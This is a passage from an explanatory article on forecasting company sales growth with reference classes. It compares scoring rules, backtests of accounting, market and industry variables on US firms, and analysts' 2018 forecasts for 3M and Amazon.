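The first term penalizes forecasts that are far from the outcome. The second corrects for the spread of the class. Without this correction, the rule would favor forecasts that are too narrow. The score is in the same units as growth, and lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists this score as strictly proper, along with the logarithmic score, which depends on the forecast's density at the outcome. The logarithmic score is less convenient here because a reference class is a list of growth rates, which a forecaster would first have to smooth into a curve.

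Suppose a class has two members, which grew by 0% and 20%, and the firm grows by 0%. The firm's growth is on average 10 points away from the members' growth. Two members drawn at random, with replacement, are the same half of the time and 20 points apart the other half, so they are also 10 points apart on average. The score is the first average minus half of the second, or 10 − 5 = 5 points. A class whose members all grew by 0% would score 0.

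The next table applies the CRPS to the two groups of firms with standard deviations of 5 points. It adds two forecasters who identify a firm's group correctly only 80% of the time.

| Forecast for each firm | Calibrated over all firms | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed class, half from each group | Yes | 6.4 points |
| The firm's own group | Yes | 2.8 points |
| The group the firm seems to belong to, right 80% of the time | No | 5.7 points |
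| 80% from that group and 20% from the other | Yes | 5.1 points |

The first two forecasts have the same quantile gap, but the sharper one's CRPS is less than half the other's. The last two rows show that a forecaster who is right about a firm's group 80% of the time does better by including some firms from the other group than by using only the apparent group. If the forecaster were right less than 75% of the time, using only the apparent group would be worse than using the mixed class.

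Gneiting and colleagues also calculated the CRPS for their four simulated forecasters. The ideal forecaster scored 0.56, Hamill's 0.61, the unfocused 0.63 and the climatological 0.78.

### Why Theising didn't use them

Theising gives two reasons for relying on calibration alone. First, sales growth is so hard to forecast that the main goal is to find any calibrated forecast, which analysts could use to correct biased estimates. Second, proper scores can be compared only if they cover the same cases, but each reference variable is missing for different firms. Ten-year sales growth, for example, is unavailable for 55% of the firm-years, and the price-to-earnings ratio for 33%. Keeping only the cases with every variable would leave a small sample of mostly established companies.

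The first reason is weak because a calibrated forecast can make a good estimate worse. Suppose an analyst correctly expects a fast-growing firm to grow by 20%. That is the 75th percentile of the mixed class, so the estimate looks optimistic, but moving it toward the class average of 10% would make it wrong. Finding a calibrated class is also not very hard at short horizons, since even the market-wide class is off by only half a percentage point on average at one year.

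The second reason is partly right. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that scores for different sets of cases mix up the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a forecaster who knows only how often events happen. Their average Brier score will be 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time, though they are no more skilled at forecasting the second kind. Similarly, a variable that requires ten years of accounts would have a low CRPS partly because older firms are steadier.

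Extreme growth rates would make the comparison worse. A single firm that starts with almost no sales can raise the average CRPS by more than 3 points, just as it raises mean growth, while the best forecast in the example above scores only 2.8 points. Including that firm for one variable but not for another could change which variable ranks higher. A forecaster could reduce the problem by counting all growth above, say, 100% as 100%, for both the firm and the class members. The score would still be proper.

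But missing data also affect the quantile gap, because the backtests calculated it on different firms for each variable. The gap is less sensitive to difficulty, since a perfectly calibrated method scores 0 on easy and hard cases alike, but a method that is well calibrated for old companies may not be for young ones. Theising and colleagues recognized this risk, so they repeated their backtest using only cases with data on the best variable, and past changes in operating margin still came first. They could have calculated the CRPS on the same restricted sample.

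A forecaster can also compare methods two at a time, using only the cases that both can forecast. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a study of COVID-19 forecasts, did this because its forecasts covered different dates. For each pair, it divided one method's average score on their shared dates by the other's, then combined the ratios into one overall score for each method.

The market-wide class is a natural benchmark for sales growth because it exists for every firm. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) defines the skill score as the relative improvement in expected score over a benchmark. With the market-wide class as the benchmark, the skill score would measure how much a reference variable improves the forecast. The figures below are invented.

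| Reference variable | Firms scored | CRPS of the class | CRPS of the market-wide class, same firms | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current operating margin | Nearly all | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10% |
| Ten-year sales growth | Older firms only | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5% |

Ten-year growth has the lower CRPS, but current margin improves the forecast more. Skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Gneiting and Raftery note that for skill scores based on the Brier score, the possible gain from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of independent cases grows, and the same may hold for other scores.

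The two skill scores in the table still describe different groups of firms. Ten-year growth might have helped more, or less, with the young firms, which have no ten-year record. A fairer test would compare ten-year growth with current margin on the older firms, and current margin with other available variables, such as sales and total assets, on the young ones.

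## Which accounting and market variables worked best

Two backtests compared reference variables on the same data for US firms from 1950 to 2019. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth*, a 2021 preprint by Theising and colleagues that was published in a journal in 2023, tested one variable at a time. Theising tested combinations of variables in 2024. Both studies rank reference classes mainly by the quantile gap, which measures calibration but not how narrow the forecasts are. A lower gap is better.

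The first backtest covered 27 variables. Seven describe the firm at the time of the forecast: sales, total assets, shareholder equity, operating margin, the price-to-book ratio, the price-to-earnings ratio and beta (sensitivity to the market). The other 20 describe the firm's record: its sales growth over the past one, two and so on up to ten years, and the change in its operating margin over the same ten periods. For each variable, Theising and colleagues built classes containing 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the candidates, drawn from windows of 5, 10, 20 or 30 years, which makes 324 classes for each horizon. They added 12 benchmarks based on Mauboussin and Callahan's size deciles and on industry codes.

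### Changes in operating margin

Reference classes of firms with similar past changes in operating margin were the best calibrated at every horizon. The table gives each method's lowest quantile gap across all windows and class sizes. The scores for the market-wide class come from Theising's later backtest.

| Basis of the class | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past change in operating margin | 0.0155 | 0.0286 | 0.0312 | 0.0432 |
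| Current operating margin | 0.0279 | 0.0598 | 0.0851 | 0.1112 |
| Market-wide class | 0.0454 | 0.0924 | 0.1428 | 0.2845 |
| Sales, size deciles | 0.0516 | 0.1028 | 0.1600 | 0.2270 |
| Sales, nearest firms | 0.0524 | 0.1057 | 0.1650 | 0.2099 |

Reference classes based on margin change had an average error of 0.17 percentage points for one-year forecasts and 0.48 for ten-year forecasts, compared with 0.5 and 3.2 for the market-wide class. The choice of class therefore matters much more for long forecasts.

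The best period for measuring margin change was six years for the one-year forecast, seven for the three-year forecast, ten for the five-year forecast and six for the ten-year forecast. This irregular pattern suggests that the exact period is unimportant, and so do the scores. In Theising's 2024 recalculation, which gave slightly different results, changes over three, five, six, seven, nine and ten years all had gaps between 0.0157 and 0.0202 at the one-year horizon. In the first backtest, margin changes took the top 23 of 336 places at one year and between 28 and 36 of the top places at the longer horizons, so their success did not come from a single lucky setting.

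Class size made little difference. With the six-year margin change, the gap at one year was 0.0155 for a class of 2.5% of candidates and 0.0161 for a class of 1%.

The length of the window mattered far more. All the winning classes drew on 30 years of cases. For ten-year forecasts, the gap for the best margin-change class rose from 0.0432 with a 30-year window to 0.2033 with a ten-year window and 0.2926 with a five-year window, which was slightly worse than the market-wide class at its best. An analyst with only a few years of data would do better using current operating margin for one-year forecasts, where the gap was 0.0279 with a ten-year window and 0.0303 with a five-year one.

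### What a margin change does to a forecast

Theising and colleagues built classes for imaginary firms in 2018 to see how the best-performing variable, the six-year change in operating margin, affects a forecast. They ranked the actual firms by this variable and placed an imaginary firm at every tenth percentile. The table gives the one-year forecasts for five of the imaginary firms. Margin changes are yearly averages, so −3.50 points means a fall of 21 points over the six years. The standard deviation leaves out the highest and lowest 2.5% of growth rates.

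| Percentile | Margin change per year (points) | Median growth forecast | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −3.50 | −0.04% | 26.7 |
| 30th | −0.74 | 1.39% | 14.6 |
| 50th | −0.03 | 3.40% | 12.5 |
| 70th | 0.68 | 3.77% | 14.1 |
| 90th | 4.48 | 4.67% | 28.6 |

Median growth rises from about zero to 4.7%. Most of the rise comes in the lower half of the ranking, so a shrinking margin predicts low growth more clearly than a growing margin predicts high growth.

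Past margin change separates steady firms from erratic ones better than it separates slow growers from fast ones, because the spread of sales growth changes much more than the median does. The spread is narrowest for firms with stable margins and more than twice as wide at the 10th and 90th percentiles of margin change. The ten-year forecasts are also least spread out in the middle, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points there, 10.8 at the 10th percentile and 10.6 at the 90th.

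Theising and colleagues acknowledge that margins are not commonly known as drivers of sales growth. They explain the link by noting that an operating margin reflects many things, including the intensity of competition in an industry and the strength of the company's position within it. A company with a rising margin is probably gaining on its competitors, so its sales should grow faster.

This fits the rise in the median but not the V shape, since it doesn't explain why a rising margin should make future growth less certain. A simpler explanation for both ends of the V is that operating margin is a ratio to sales, so it swings most in firms with low or unstable sales, whose growth also varies most. A drug developer whose sales go from $1 million to $3 million can improve its margin by hundreds of percentage points, and its sales next year could triple again or disappear. This is consistent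 with Silva and Moreira's finding that profitability hardly improved point forecasts in Portugal, because a variable can help a lot in predicting the range of outcomes but little in predicting the middle.

The medians are also less orderly at longer horizons. In the five-year forecasts, median growth falls from 3.2% at the 60th percentile to 1.9% at the 70th, but it should rise if a growing margin means faster growth. Some of this is probably sampling error, because each class at that horizon contains only 1% of the candidates.

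### Size

Size deciles, the basis of the published base-rate tables, scored worse than the market-wide class at one, three and five years. This is one of the few like-for-like comparisons in either backtest. Both methods can forecast the same firms because every firm in the data reports sales, and their forecasts cover the same years because both did best with the same window at each horizon.

The differences are small, however, averaging 0.07 percentage points per quantile at one year and 0.19 at five. At ten years, the gap was 20% lower than the market-wide class's with size deciles and 26% lower with the nearest firms by sales.

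Theising attributes the weak result to Gibrat's law. If growth were strictly independent of size, as the law holds, choosing firms by sales would be like choosing them at random, and size classes would score about the same as the market-wide class, which they do. But larger firms grow more steadily. An investor in a company with $20 billion in sales needs to know that such companies rarely grow or shrink by half in a year, and that information does not improve a size class's quantile gap. The scores are therefore good evidence that size does not improve calibration over a few years, but they are not a reason for investors to ignore it.

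### Past sales growth

Past growth on its own scored worse than current operating margin at every horizon. It became useful in combination with margin changes.

Theising found these combinations with a step-by-step search. For each horizon, the search paired each of the three best single variables with every other variable. It then added a third variable to each of the three best pairs, and continued in this way up to six variables. At every step it tried 60 settings, which varied the window, the class size and the way of combining the variables. The table gives the lowest gap for each number of variables.

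| Number of variables | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0157 | 0.0290 | 0.0320 | 0.0441 |
| 2 | 0.0114 | 0.0239 | 0.0230 | 0.0401 |
| 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0223 | 0.0264 | 0.0409 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 0.0233 | 0.0265 | 0.0388 |
| 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0268 | 0.0271 | 0.0419 |
| 6 | 0.0076 | 0.0293 | 0.0275 | 0.0403 |

The best single variable was always a margin change, and the best sets of two or more all consisted of past growth rates and margin changes. For five-year forecasts, for example, the best pair was sales growth over the past ten years and the margin change over the past six. The best set for one-year forecasts had four growth rates and one margin change. Past growth reduced the gap by 58% at one year, 23% at three years, 28% at five and 12% at ten. Adding more than two or three variables mostly made no difference or made forecasts worse, except at one year.

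Theising takes the strong performance of past growth as evidence that growth persists, contrary to Gibrat's law. The runs of good years reported by Chan and colleagues are better evidence of persistence, because a class chosen by a useless variable is a random sample of the candidates, and a random sample can still be well calibrated. Requiring ten years of past growth also limits both the class and the firms being forecast to older companies, which could improve calibration even if their past growth didn't predict their future growth.

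### Price ratios and beta

The stock-market variables did best when data were short. Theising also tested all 127 possible combinations of the seven current variables, the ones that need no growth or margin history. Before he added principal components, the best of them relied on beta and the price-to-earnings ratio at every horizon:

| Horizon | Variables | Window | Quantile gap | Best margin change |
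|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Beta, price-to-earnings | 5 years | 0.0158 | 0.0157 |
| 3 years | Beta, price-to-earnings, price-to-book | 10 years | 0.0319 | 0.0290 |
| 5 years | Beta, price-to-earnings | 30 years | 0.0492 | 0.0320 |
| 10 years | Beta, price-to-earnings | 30 years | 0.0679 | 0.0441 |

For one-year forecasts, beta and the price-to-earnings ratio worked as well as the best margin change. They needed five years of data, while the margin change needed 36. That included 30 years of candidates and six more years to calculate the change for the oldest. The market variables fell behind at longer horizons. Theising suggests that share prices mostly reflect short-term expectations, which would explain this.

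The price-to-earnings ratio was also the best single variable for five-year forecasts when the window was only five years long, with a gap of 0.1096, well below the market-wide class's 0.1428. This may be partly because negative ratios put loss-making firms at one end of the ranking, which groups them together. The ratio works poorly for firms near zero profit, but few firms are that close to zero.

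The price-to-book ratio contributed least. At one year, adding it to beta and the price-to-earnings ratio raised the gap from 0.0158 to 0.0199. It improved the score at three years, and it appears in some of the good five-year classes alongside operating margin.

All three variables require a listed share with a trading history, so they cannot be used for private companies. About a third of the firm-years lack one or more of them.

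### Combining many variables

Theising got the best results by using principal components to compress many variables into two or three. The next table shows the best class at each horizon. "All current" means the seven current variables, and "record" means both past sales growth and past margin changes. The last column compares the gap with that of the best single variable.

| Horizon | Variables | Components | Window | Quantile gap | Reduction |
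|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | All current, 1-year record | 3 | 30 years | 0.0045 | 71% |
| 3 years | All current, 1- to 3-year record | 3 | 20 years | 0.0146 | 50% |
| 5 years | All current, 1- to 5-year record | 2 | 30 years | 0.0179 | 44% |
| 10 years | Sales, assets, equity, margin, 1- to 5-year record | 2 | 30 years | 0.0275 | 38% |

The gap was 84% to 90% smaller than with the market-wide class. Compared with using a single variable, the average error of a quantile fell from 0.17 to 0.05 percentage points at one year and from 0.49 to 0.31 points at ten years. An investor would hardly notice these improvements, given how uncertain any one firm's growth is.

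The components improved the forecasts more than the variables did. When Theising used the same nine variables for one-year forecasts without components, the lowest gap was 0.0584, which is 13 times the winner's gap and worse than using no variables. Three of the nine variables measure size, which did badly alone, and the components keep size from being counted three times.

They also require less company history. The best one-year class requires only the previous year's accounts, while the best single variable requires accounts from six years earlier. Even a class that uses no history, only the current variables and their components, beat the best margin change at every horizon, by 35% at one year, 18% at three and five years, and 27% at ten years. It is therefore the most practical option for a company listed only long enough to have a beta.

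Taking the union of the separate classes was the best way to combine the components at every horizon. Theising explains this by the outside view, in which cases that are only superficially similar predict better than a narrow focus on what makes a case unique. But the union also has an unrelated advantage in this backtest. If one variable's forecast is too high for a group of firms and another's is too low, the errors partly cancel in the union, which improves the pooled score. The score also can't penalize the union for its wide forecasts.

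The class closest to the union in calibration selected firms by the sum of their rank differences on all the components. Its gap was 0.0186 at five years and 0.0284 at ten, within 0.001 of the union's. The method comes from company valuation. In *Stick to the Fundamentals and Discover Your Peers* (2017), Knudsen, Kold and Plenborg chose comparable companies by adding up rank differences on measures of profitability, growth and risk, and estimated companies' values more accurately than with peers from the same industry. Because its members must be fairly close on every component, this class probably gives narrower forecasts than the union, which would make it the better choice when calibration is nearly equal. Neither backtest measured the width of the forecasts.

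### Different firms and different years

The methods did not all forecast the same firms because some data were missing. Current operating margin is available for 94% of firm-years, the six-year change in margin for 57%, and the ten-year change for 42%. The market-wide class requires none of these variables, so its score includes young companies, which are the hardest to forecast and which a margin-change class excludes.

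Margin changes still came first when Theising and colleagues repeated the backtest on a common set of firm-years, but they did not publish the scores. That check did not include the market-wide class, which Theising added in 2024 without reporting a similar check. The most important comparison, between choosing firms by margin change and not choosing at all, has therefore not been tested on the same firms. Restricting the market-wide class to firms with at least six years of accounts might close much of the gap between 0.0155 and 0.0454, or very little of it.

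Some of the combined classes gave forecasts for only a small minority of firms. One of the best five-year classes made from current variables is the intersection of operating margin, shareholder equity and price-to-book, with a gap of 0.0543. Its average distance over the nine quantiles is 0.0060, so its largest distance must be at least that. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest distance times the square root of the number of forecasts, was 0.65. There were therefore at most (0.65 ÷ 0.0060)², or about 12,000, forecasts, though Theising gives 100,000 to 300,000 as the usual range. The likely cause is the rule that a class needs at least 20 members. If the three variables were unrelated, three classes that each held 2.5% of 100,000 candidates would have fewer than two firms in common. Only firms that ranked close to many others on all three variables could have had a class.

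The methods were also tested on different years, because a backtest can begin only when the data contain a full window of past cases. One-year forecasts start in 1980 with a 30-year window and in 1955 with a five-year window. The best margin-change class used the 30-year window and the best market-wide class used the five-year window, so their scores for one-year forecasts cover periods that start 25 years apart. Part of the apparent benefit of a long window may come from skipping the years before 1980.

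Requiring a long record also favors survivors. To enter the ten-year test of the six-year margin change, a firm had to report accounts from six years before the forecast to ten years after it, a span of 16 years. The combined winner at ten years needs a record almost as long, 15 years. At one year, the combined winner needs only two years, against seven for the margin change, so the one-year result is more representative of ordinary firms than the ten-year result.

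### Picking a winner from 67,420

Each forecast in the backtests used only information available at the time, but Theising chose the best methods using results from the whole period. He scored 67,420 combinations of variables and settings at each horizon and reported those with the lowest scores. The step-by-step search produced 21,780 of them, sets built around the current variables 8,100, and sets with principal components 37,200, and the other 340 were benchmarks. Some of the sets he used with principal components had scored best in the earlier searches on the same data.

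When many methods are compared, the lowest score usually understates that method's true quantile gap. If 1,000 methods all had the same true gap of 0.010, and chance moved each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best would score about 0.0035 on average. Theising's combinations overlap heavily, so chance would lower the best score by less than in this example. Even so, the gaps of the three best one-year classes are only 0.0001 apart, so their order is not meaningful.

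At one and three years, the classes with principal components had a smaller quantile gap than the simpler unions of past growth and margin changes, but higher Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises statistics. The 71% reduction at one year is partly a result of the choice of score.

Theising could have answered the objection by picking the best method from forecasts made up to, say, 1999 and reporting its score on later ones, much as Wu and colleagues held back their last eight quarters for testing.

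Selection alone is unlikely to explain the large differences. The market-wide class had a gap about three times that of the best margin change at one year and more than six times at ten years, and many versions of the margin change gave similar results. But the ten-year figures rest on less evidence than the number of cases suggests. With a 30-year window, ten-year forecasts start in 1989 and cover growth up to 2019, which is only three decades that don't overlap. If growth happened to be lower in those decades than before, the market-wide class would look badly calibrated for that reason, and three decades are too few to tell whether the pattern will continue.

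The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the differences between methods are statistically significant in either backtest. An ordinary test would be of little help with so many cases. Theising and colleagues suggest a test of relevant differences, to check whether a difference is larger than some amount that matters. They propose basing that amount on the loss an investor would suffer from correcting an analyst's forecast with the wrong class. The test would also have to allow for firms sharing good and bad years, for example by repeatedly drawing whole years at random from the record and recalculating the scores each time.

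## Industry group as a reference class

Most analysts choose comparable companies by industry. Textbooks recommend it, and brokerage firms assign each analyst to one line of business. Companies that sell similar products depend on the same customers, so their sales should rise and fall for the same reasons. When developers build fewer offices, for example, makers of structural steel lose orders.

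Industries may also differ in lasting ways. Fairfield, Ramnath and Yohn (2009), in *Do Industry‐Level Analyses Improve Forecasts of Financial Performance?*, cite a large body of research finding that barriers to entry and similar conditions affect how firms perform. A regulated water company, for example, has no local rivals, while anyone can open a restaurant. But firms in the same industry can differ greatly in size and costs, so they may be no more alike than firms grouped by accounting figures.

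### Industry codes and the firms they misplace

Theising and colleagues used SIC codes for their industry classes. The US government last revised these codes in 1987, and many data providers have since adopted newer systems. The Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), which the index companies MSCI and Standard & Poor's introduced in 1999, assigns each company to one of 11 sectors and then to narrower groups, mainly by the line of business that earns most of its revenue. The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), the government's replacement for SIC, groups businesses by how they produce things.

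Old industry codes fit new businesses badly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which still uses SIC codes, lists Netflix under video tape rental and Amazon under catalog and mail-order houses. The three-digit group for computer services includes Alphabet, Microsoft and the payroll processor ADP, three companies whose customers and growth prospects have little in common.

A single code also can't describe a diversified company. In 2018 Amazon earned more than half of its operating profit from cloud computing, which is unrelated to mail order. Such companies are common. Schröder and Yim studied US firms outside finance and utilities in *Industry Effects in Firm and Segment Profitability Forecasting* (2018), and only about half of their observations came from companies that consistently reported a single line of business.

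Companies can influence their own classification too. Schröder and Yim cite evidence that some firms manipulate their reported sales to make one line of business look like the largest. A company with 51% of its sales in hardware and 49% in software could change its industry by reporting just over 1% of its total sales as software instead of hardware.

Some researchers instead group firms by how the companies describe their own products. The economists Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips compared the business descriptions in the annual reports that US companies file with the SEC. They measured the similarity of two companies by the product words their descriptions share:

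similarity = shared words ÷ √(words in the first description × words in the second)

If one description has 200 such words, another has 50, and they share 20, the similarity is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. Companies count as competitors if their similarity is above a cutoff.

This method gives each firm its own list of peers, which can change every year. Amazon could match both a supermarket chain and a cloud provider, even though those two have little in common. But few companies filed their reports electronically before the mid-1990s, so a ten-year sales forecast made in 2018 could draw on only about a dozen years of cases. Neither Theising's backtest nor the earlier one included such a grouping.

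### How industry classes scored

The backtests used two-digit and three-digit SIC groups. Each firm's reference class contained every past case from its group. The table shows the lowest quantile gap for each method across the four windows.

| Reference class | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit industry | 0.0653 | 0.1423 | 0.2136 | 0.2561 |
| Three-digit industry | 0.0935 | 0.1863 | 0.2179 | 0.2859 |
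| Market-wide class | 0.0454 | 0.0924 | 0.1428 | 0.2845 |

In the backtest by Theising and colleagues, grouping firms by industry gave less accurate forecasts of sales growth at one, three and five years than putting all firms in a single market-wide class. At one year, two-digit industry groups had an average error of 0.7 percentage points per quantile, compared with 0.5 for the market-wide class. At five years the errors were 2.4 and 1.6 points. Two-digit groups ranked 201st of the 336 methods at one year and 289th at five.

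Two-digit groups beat the market-wide class by about 10% at ten years, but they still missed by an average of 2.8 points. Three-digit groups did worse than two-digit groups at every horizon and no better than the market-wide class even at ten years.

These comparisons are fairer than most in the backtests. Every firm has an industry code, so the methods covered nearly the same firms, differing only in those whose industry had fewer than 20 past cases. At the one-, three- and ten-year horizons, the two-digit groups and the market-wide class also did best with the same window, so their forecasts cover the same years. At the five-year horizon, the two-digit groups did best with a 30-year window and the market-wide class with a five-year window, so the gap between their results is harder to interpret.

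Theising attributes the poor scores to Stanley and colleagues' finding that growth rates are distributed similarly across very different kinds of firms. But if industry made no difference, industry groups should score about the same as the market-wide class, not worse.

Small classes explain part of the shortfall. The median three-digit group has 622 firm-years between 1950 and 2019, or about 44 in a five-year window if they were spread evenly. A quarter of the groups have 283 or fewer, or at most about 20 per window. A class of 20 random cases would have a quantile gap of about 0.02 even if it were otherwise perfect, because its probabilities are coarse. That is too small to explain why two-digit groups scored 0.05 worse than the market-wide class at three years, so industry classes must also have had systematic errors.

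### Industry-specific forecasting models

Regression studies are kinder to industry. They mostly use a simple model in which growth drifts back toward a normal level:

next year's growth = a + b × this year's growth

The researcher estimates a and b once for all firms together and once for each industry. Suppose a is 4% for all firms and 8% for software firms, and b is 0.2 for both. If a software company grew by 30% this year, the economy-wide model forecasts 10% growth for next year and the industry model forecasts 14%. For years further ahead, the forecasts approach 5% and 10%.

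Fairfield and colleagues estimated both models on rolling ten-year periods, using GICS industries with at least 100 observations. They compared the errors of more than 35,000 one-year forecasts for 1989 to 2003 and also tested forecasts five years ahead. The table shows whether the industry models were more accurate than the economy-wide one.

| Forecast | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
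| Sales growth | More accurate | More accurate |
| Growth in shareholder equity and in net operating assets | No better | More accurate |
| Return on equity and on net operating assets | No better | No better |

Industry therefore helped predict growth but not profitability. Fairfield and colleagues had expected the strongest effect for sales because most classification systems group firms by the products they sell, and accounting choices affect sales less than profits. Firms that sell the same thing can have very different costs. Industry models improved forecasts of return on equity in only nine industries, and the four with the largest gains were all utilities, where regulators limit competition and prices.

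Fairfield and colleagues found that the result for sales growth held for every classification system they tried except NAICS, which groups firms by production process and so can separate companies that compete for the same customers. They also examined about 9,000 forecasts from the research firm Value Line. The analysts' sales forecasts were closer to those of the industry model, and their return on equity forecasts to those of the economy-wide model, so analysts already seemed to use industry where it helps.

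Schröder and Yim suspected that including diversified companies had made the effect look smaller. They repeated the test on 58,708 firm-years using broad industries. The industry models forecast both profitability and sales growth better than the economy-wide model for companies with one line of business, but not for diversified companies. The benefit was also much smaller with narrower industries, such as two-digit SIC groups, which leave fewer cases for estimating a and b.

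Some diversified companies still earn nearly all their sales in one industry. Chen and Jackson (2024), in *The Impact of Diversification on Industry Effects in Firm Profitability Forecasting*, examined 28,785 firm-years from companies that reported more than one line of business. On average, the largest line brought in 83% of sales. The larger that line's share, the more the industry model improved forecasts of sales growth.

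The effect was tiny, however. Having all of a company's sales in one line, rather than half, improved accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. Across the whole sample, the industry model was closer to actual sales growth in 49.4% of cases and was 0.05 points less accurate on average. In half of cases, the two models' errors differed by less than 0.9 points, so the choice of model would hardly matter to an analyst.

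### Better point forecasts from a badly calibrated class

The regressions and the backtests give different results partly because the regressions test a single-number forecast, while the backtests test only whether the probabilities are calibrated. Grouping companies by industry can improve the single-number forecast and still make the probabilities worse if an industry's past growth only partly continues.

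Suppose that firms' growth rates vary around their industry's average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that industry averages vary around the overall average with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that an industry's average growth in one period has a correlation of 0.6 with its average growth in the next, and that all the variation is normally distributed. The next table compares three forecasts. The last column is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which also rewards sharpness.

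| Forecast | Typical error of the average | Standard deviation of the forecast | Quantile gap | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide class | 11.2 points | 11.2 points | 0 | 6.31 |
| Industry class | 11.0 points | 10.0 points | 0.117 | 6.19 |
| Industry class, corrected | 10.8 points | 10.8 points | 0 | 6.08 |

The industry class gives a slightly better point forecast than the market-wide class but much worse calibration. The market-wide class contains fast- and slow-growing industries, so its spread allows for the chance that an industry will do unexpectedly well or badly. The industry class contains only firms from one industry, so using it assumes that the industry's past average is certain to continue. Its forecast range is therefore too narrow, and too many firms fall outside it.

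The correction in the last row moves the industry's average 40% of the way back to the overall average and widens the range to allow for changes in the industry's growth. This makes the forecast calibrated and more accurate than either of the other two. If the correlation were below 0.5, the uncorrected industry class would give a less accurate point forecast than the market-wide class and would also be less well calibrated.

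Oil companies show how quickly an industry's growth can change. At the end of 2014, a one-year class with a five-year window would have contained their growth from 2010 to 2014, when oil prices were mostly rising or high. But crude fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016, and ExxonMobil's sales fell by about a third in 2015. Adding more oil companies to the class wouldn't have helped, because they had all benefited from the same high prices.

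Over ten years, booms and slumps partly cancel out, leaving lasting differences between industries such as tobacco and software. This could explain why two-digit groups beat the market-wide class only at that horizon.

In the example, the industry class also has a better CRPS than the market-wide class, despite its worse quantile gap. Industry classes may therefore still be more useful to an investor, but the backtest scores show that an analyst shouldn't take the probabilities from an industry class at face value.

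### Peers chosen by fundamentals

Analysts face the same choice when they value a company by its peers' price-to-earnings ratios. They can average the ratio over the whole industry or over a few firms that closely resemble the company. If the company is expected to earn $2 a share and its peers trade at an average of 15 times earnings, its estimated share price is $30.

Cooper and Lambertides (2023) compared these approaches in *Optimal Equity Valuation Using Multiples*, with data from 1982 to 2014. For each company, they selected the firms in its industry with the closest forecast long-term earnings growth, and measured how far the estimated price was from the actual price. The median industry contained 133 firms in a given year.

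| Peers used | Average error | Errors above 200% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 closest in growth | 30.5% | 185 |
| 5 closest in growth | 26.5% | 60 |
| 10 closest in growth | 25.1% | 30 |
| Whole industry | 26.0% | 16 |

Groups of ten firms with similar growth were as accurate on average as the whole industry, and groups of 20 were slightly more accurate, with an error of 24.6%. Smaller groups did worse mainly because they produced more extreme errors. In a group of two, one firm with an unusual share price can badly distort the estimate.

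The ten firms came from the company's own industry, so the result shows that similar growth can narrow an industry group but doesn't show that it can replace one. Cooper and Lambertides also cite an earlier study in which the whole industry gave better valuations than all firms in all industries. They were estimating current share prices, which investors may set by comparing companies within an industry, while future sales don't depend on such comparisons.

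In *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Easton, Kapons and colleagues (2021) selected comparison cases by earnings history and ignored industry. For each US company, they found the 90 past cases with the most similar earnings over two years, measured relative to market value, and used the median of the earnings that followed as their forecast. They chose the two-year span and the 90 cases using data up to 1995, then tested the method on 1998 to 2018.

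On average, only 7% of the 90 cases shared the company's two-digit SIC code, and only 16% were in the same industry under a broader 12-industry classification. The forecasts were still more accurate than those from industry-specific regressions at horizons of one to three years. Matching on additional characteristics, such as sales growth or total assets, made the forecasts less accurate. The spread of the 90 outcomes also predicted how accurate the forecast would be.

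That evidence concerns earnings, and Fairfield and colleagues found that industry helps more in forecasting sales. The natural next test for sales growth would be to choose firms with similar margin changes within the same industry, which neither backtest tried. The number of cases limits how narrow the industry can be. The median two-digit group has 2,646 firm-years over the full 70 years, so the closest 2.5% would be 66 cases. The median three-digit group would yield about 16, fewer than the 20 that the backtests required. With 12 broad industries of equal size, the class would have more than 600 cases.

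## Checking and correcting an analyst's forecast

An investor can also use a reference class to check an analyst's forecast. The investor finds the share of the class that grew by no more than the forecast. This is the same calculation as in the backtests, with the forecast in place of the actual growth rate. A share near 50% means the analyst expects a typical result. Theising suggests taking a second look at the analyst's reasons when the share is very close to 0 or 100%, but gives no cutoff.

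A growth forecast above the 90th percentile of its reference class is not necessarily an error. About one firm in ten grows that fast, so even an analyst who knew the future would make such a forecast for about one firm in ten.

### 3M and Amazon in 2018

Theising and colleagues tried the check on the industrial conglomerate 3M and on Amazon, using analysts' one-year sales forecasts from the data provider FactSet, with 2018 as the starting year. The 15 forecasts for 3M ranged from −2.35% to 3.26%, and the 43 for Amazon from 13.93% to 22.82%. Theising later placed the same forecasts in a class built from nine combined variables.

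The table shows the percentiles of the lowest and highest forecasts in three classes. The two studies report Amazon's percentiles in the last two classes and 3M's in the last. The other percentiles are estimates from the studies' tables of growth rates.

| Reference class | 3M forecasts | Amazon forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Size (sales) | 33rd to 58th | 84th to 93rd |
| Six-year margin change | 29th to 49th | 77th to 88th |
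| Combined variables | 28th to 43rd | 73rd to 80th |

Analysts expected an ordinary year for 3M by the standards of any of these classes. The range of their forecasts covered only 14.71% of the combined class, and the other members had grown faster than the highest forecast or slower than the lowest. Theising warns that such a narrow range could make investors overconfident. The warning is fair, but the range only measures how much the analysts disagreed, and fifteen people can agree on a best guess while all being very unsure of it.

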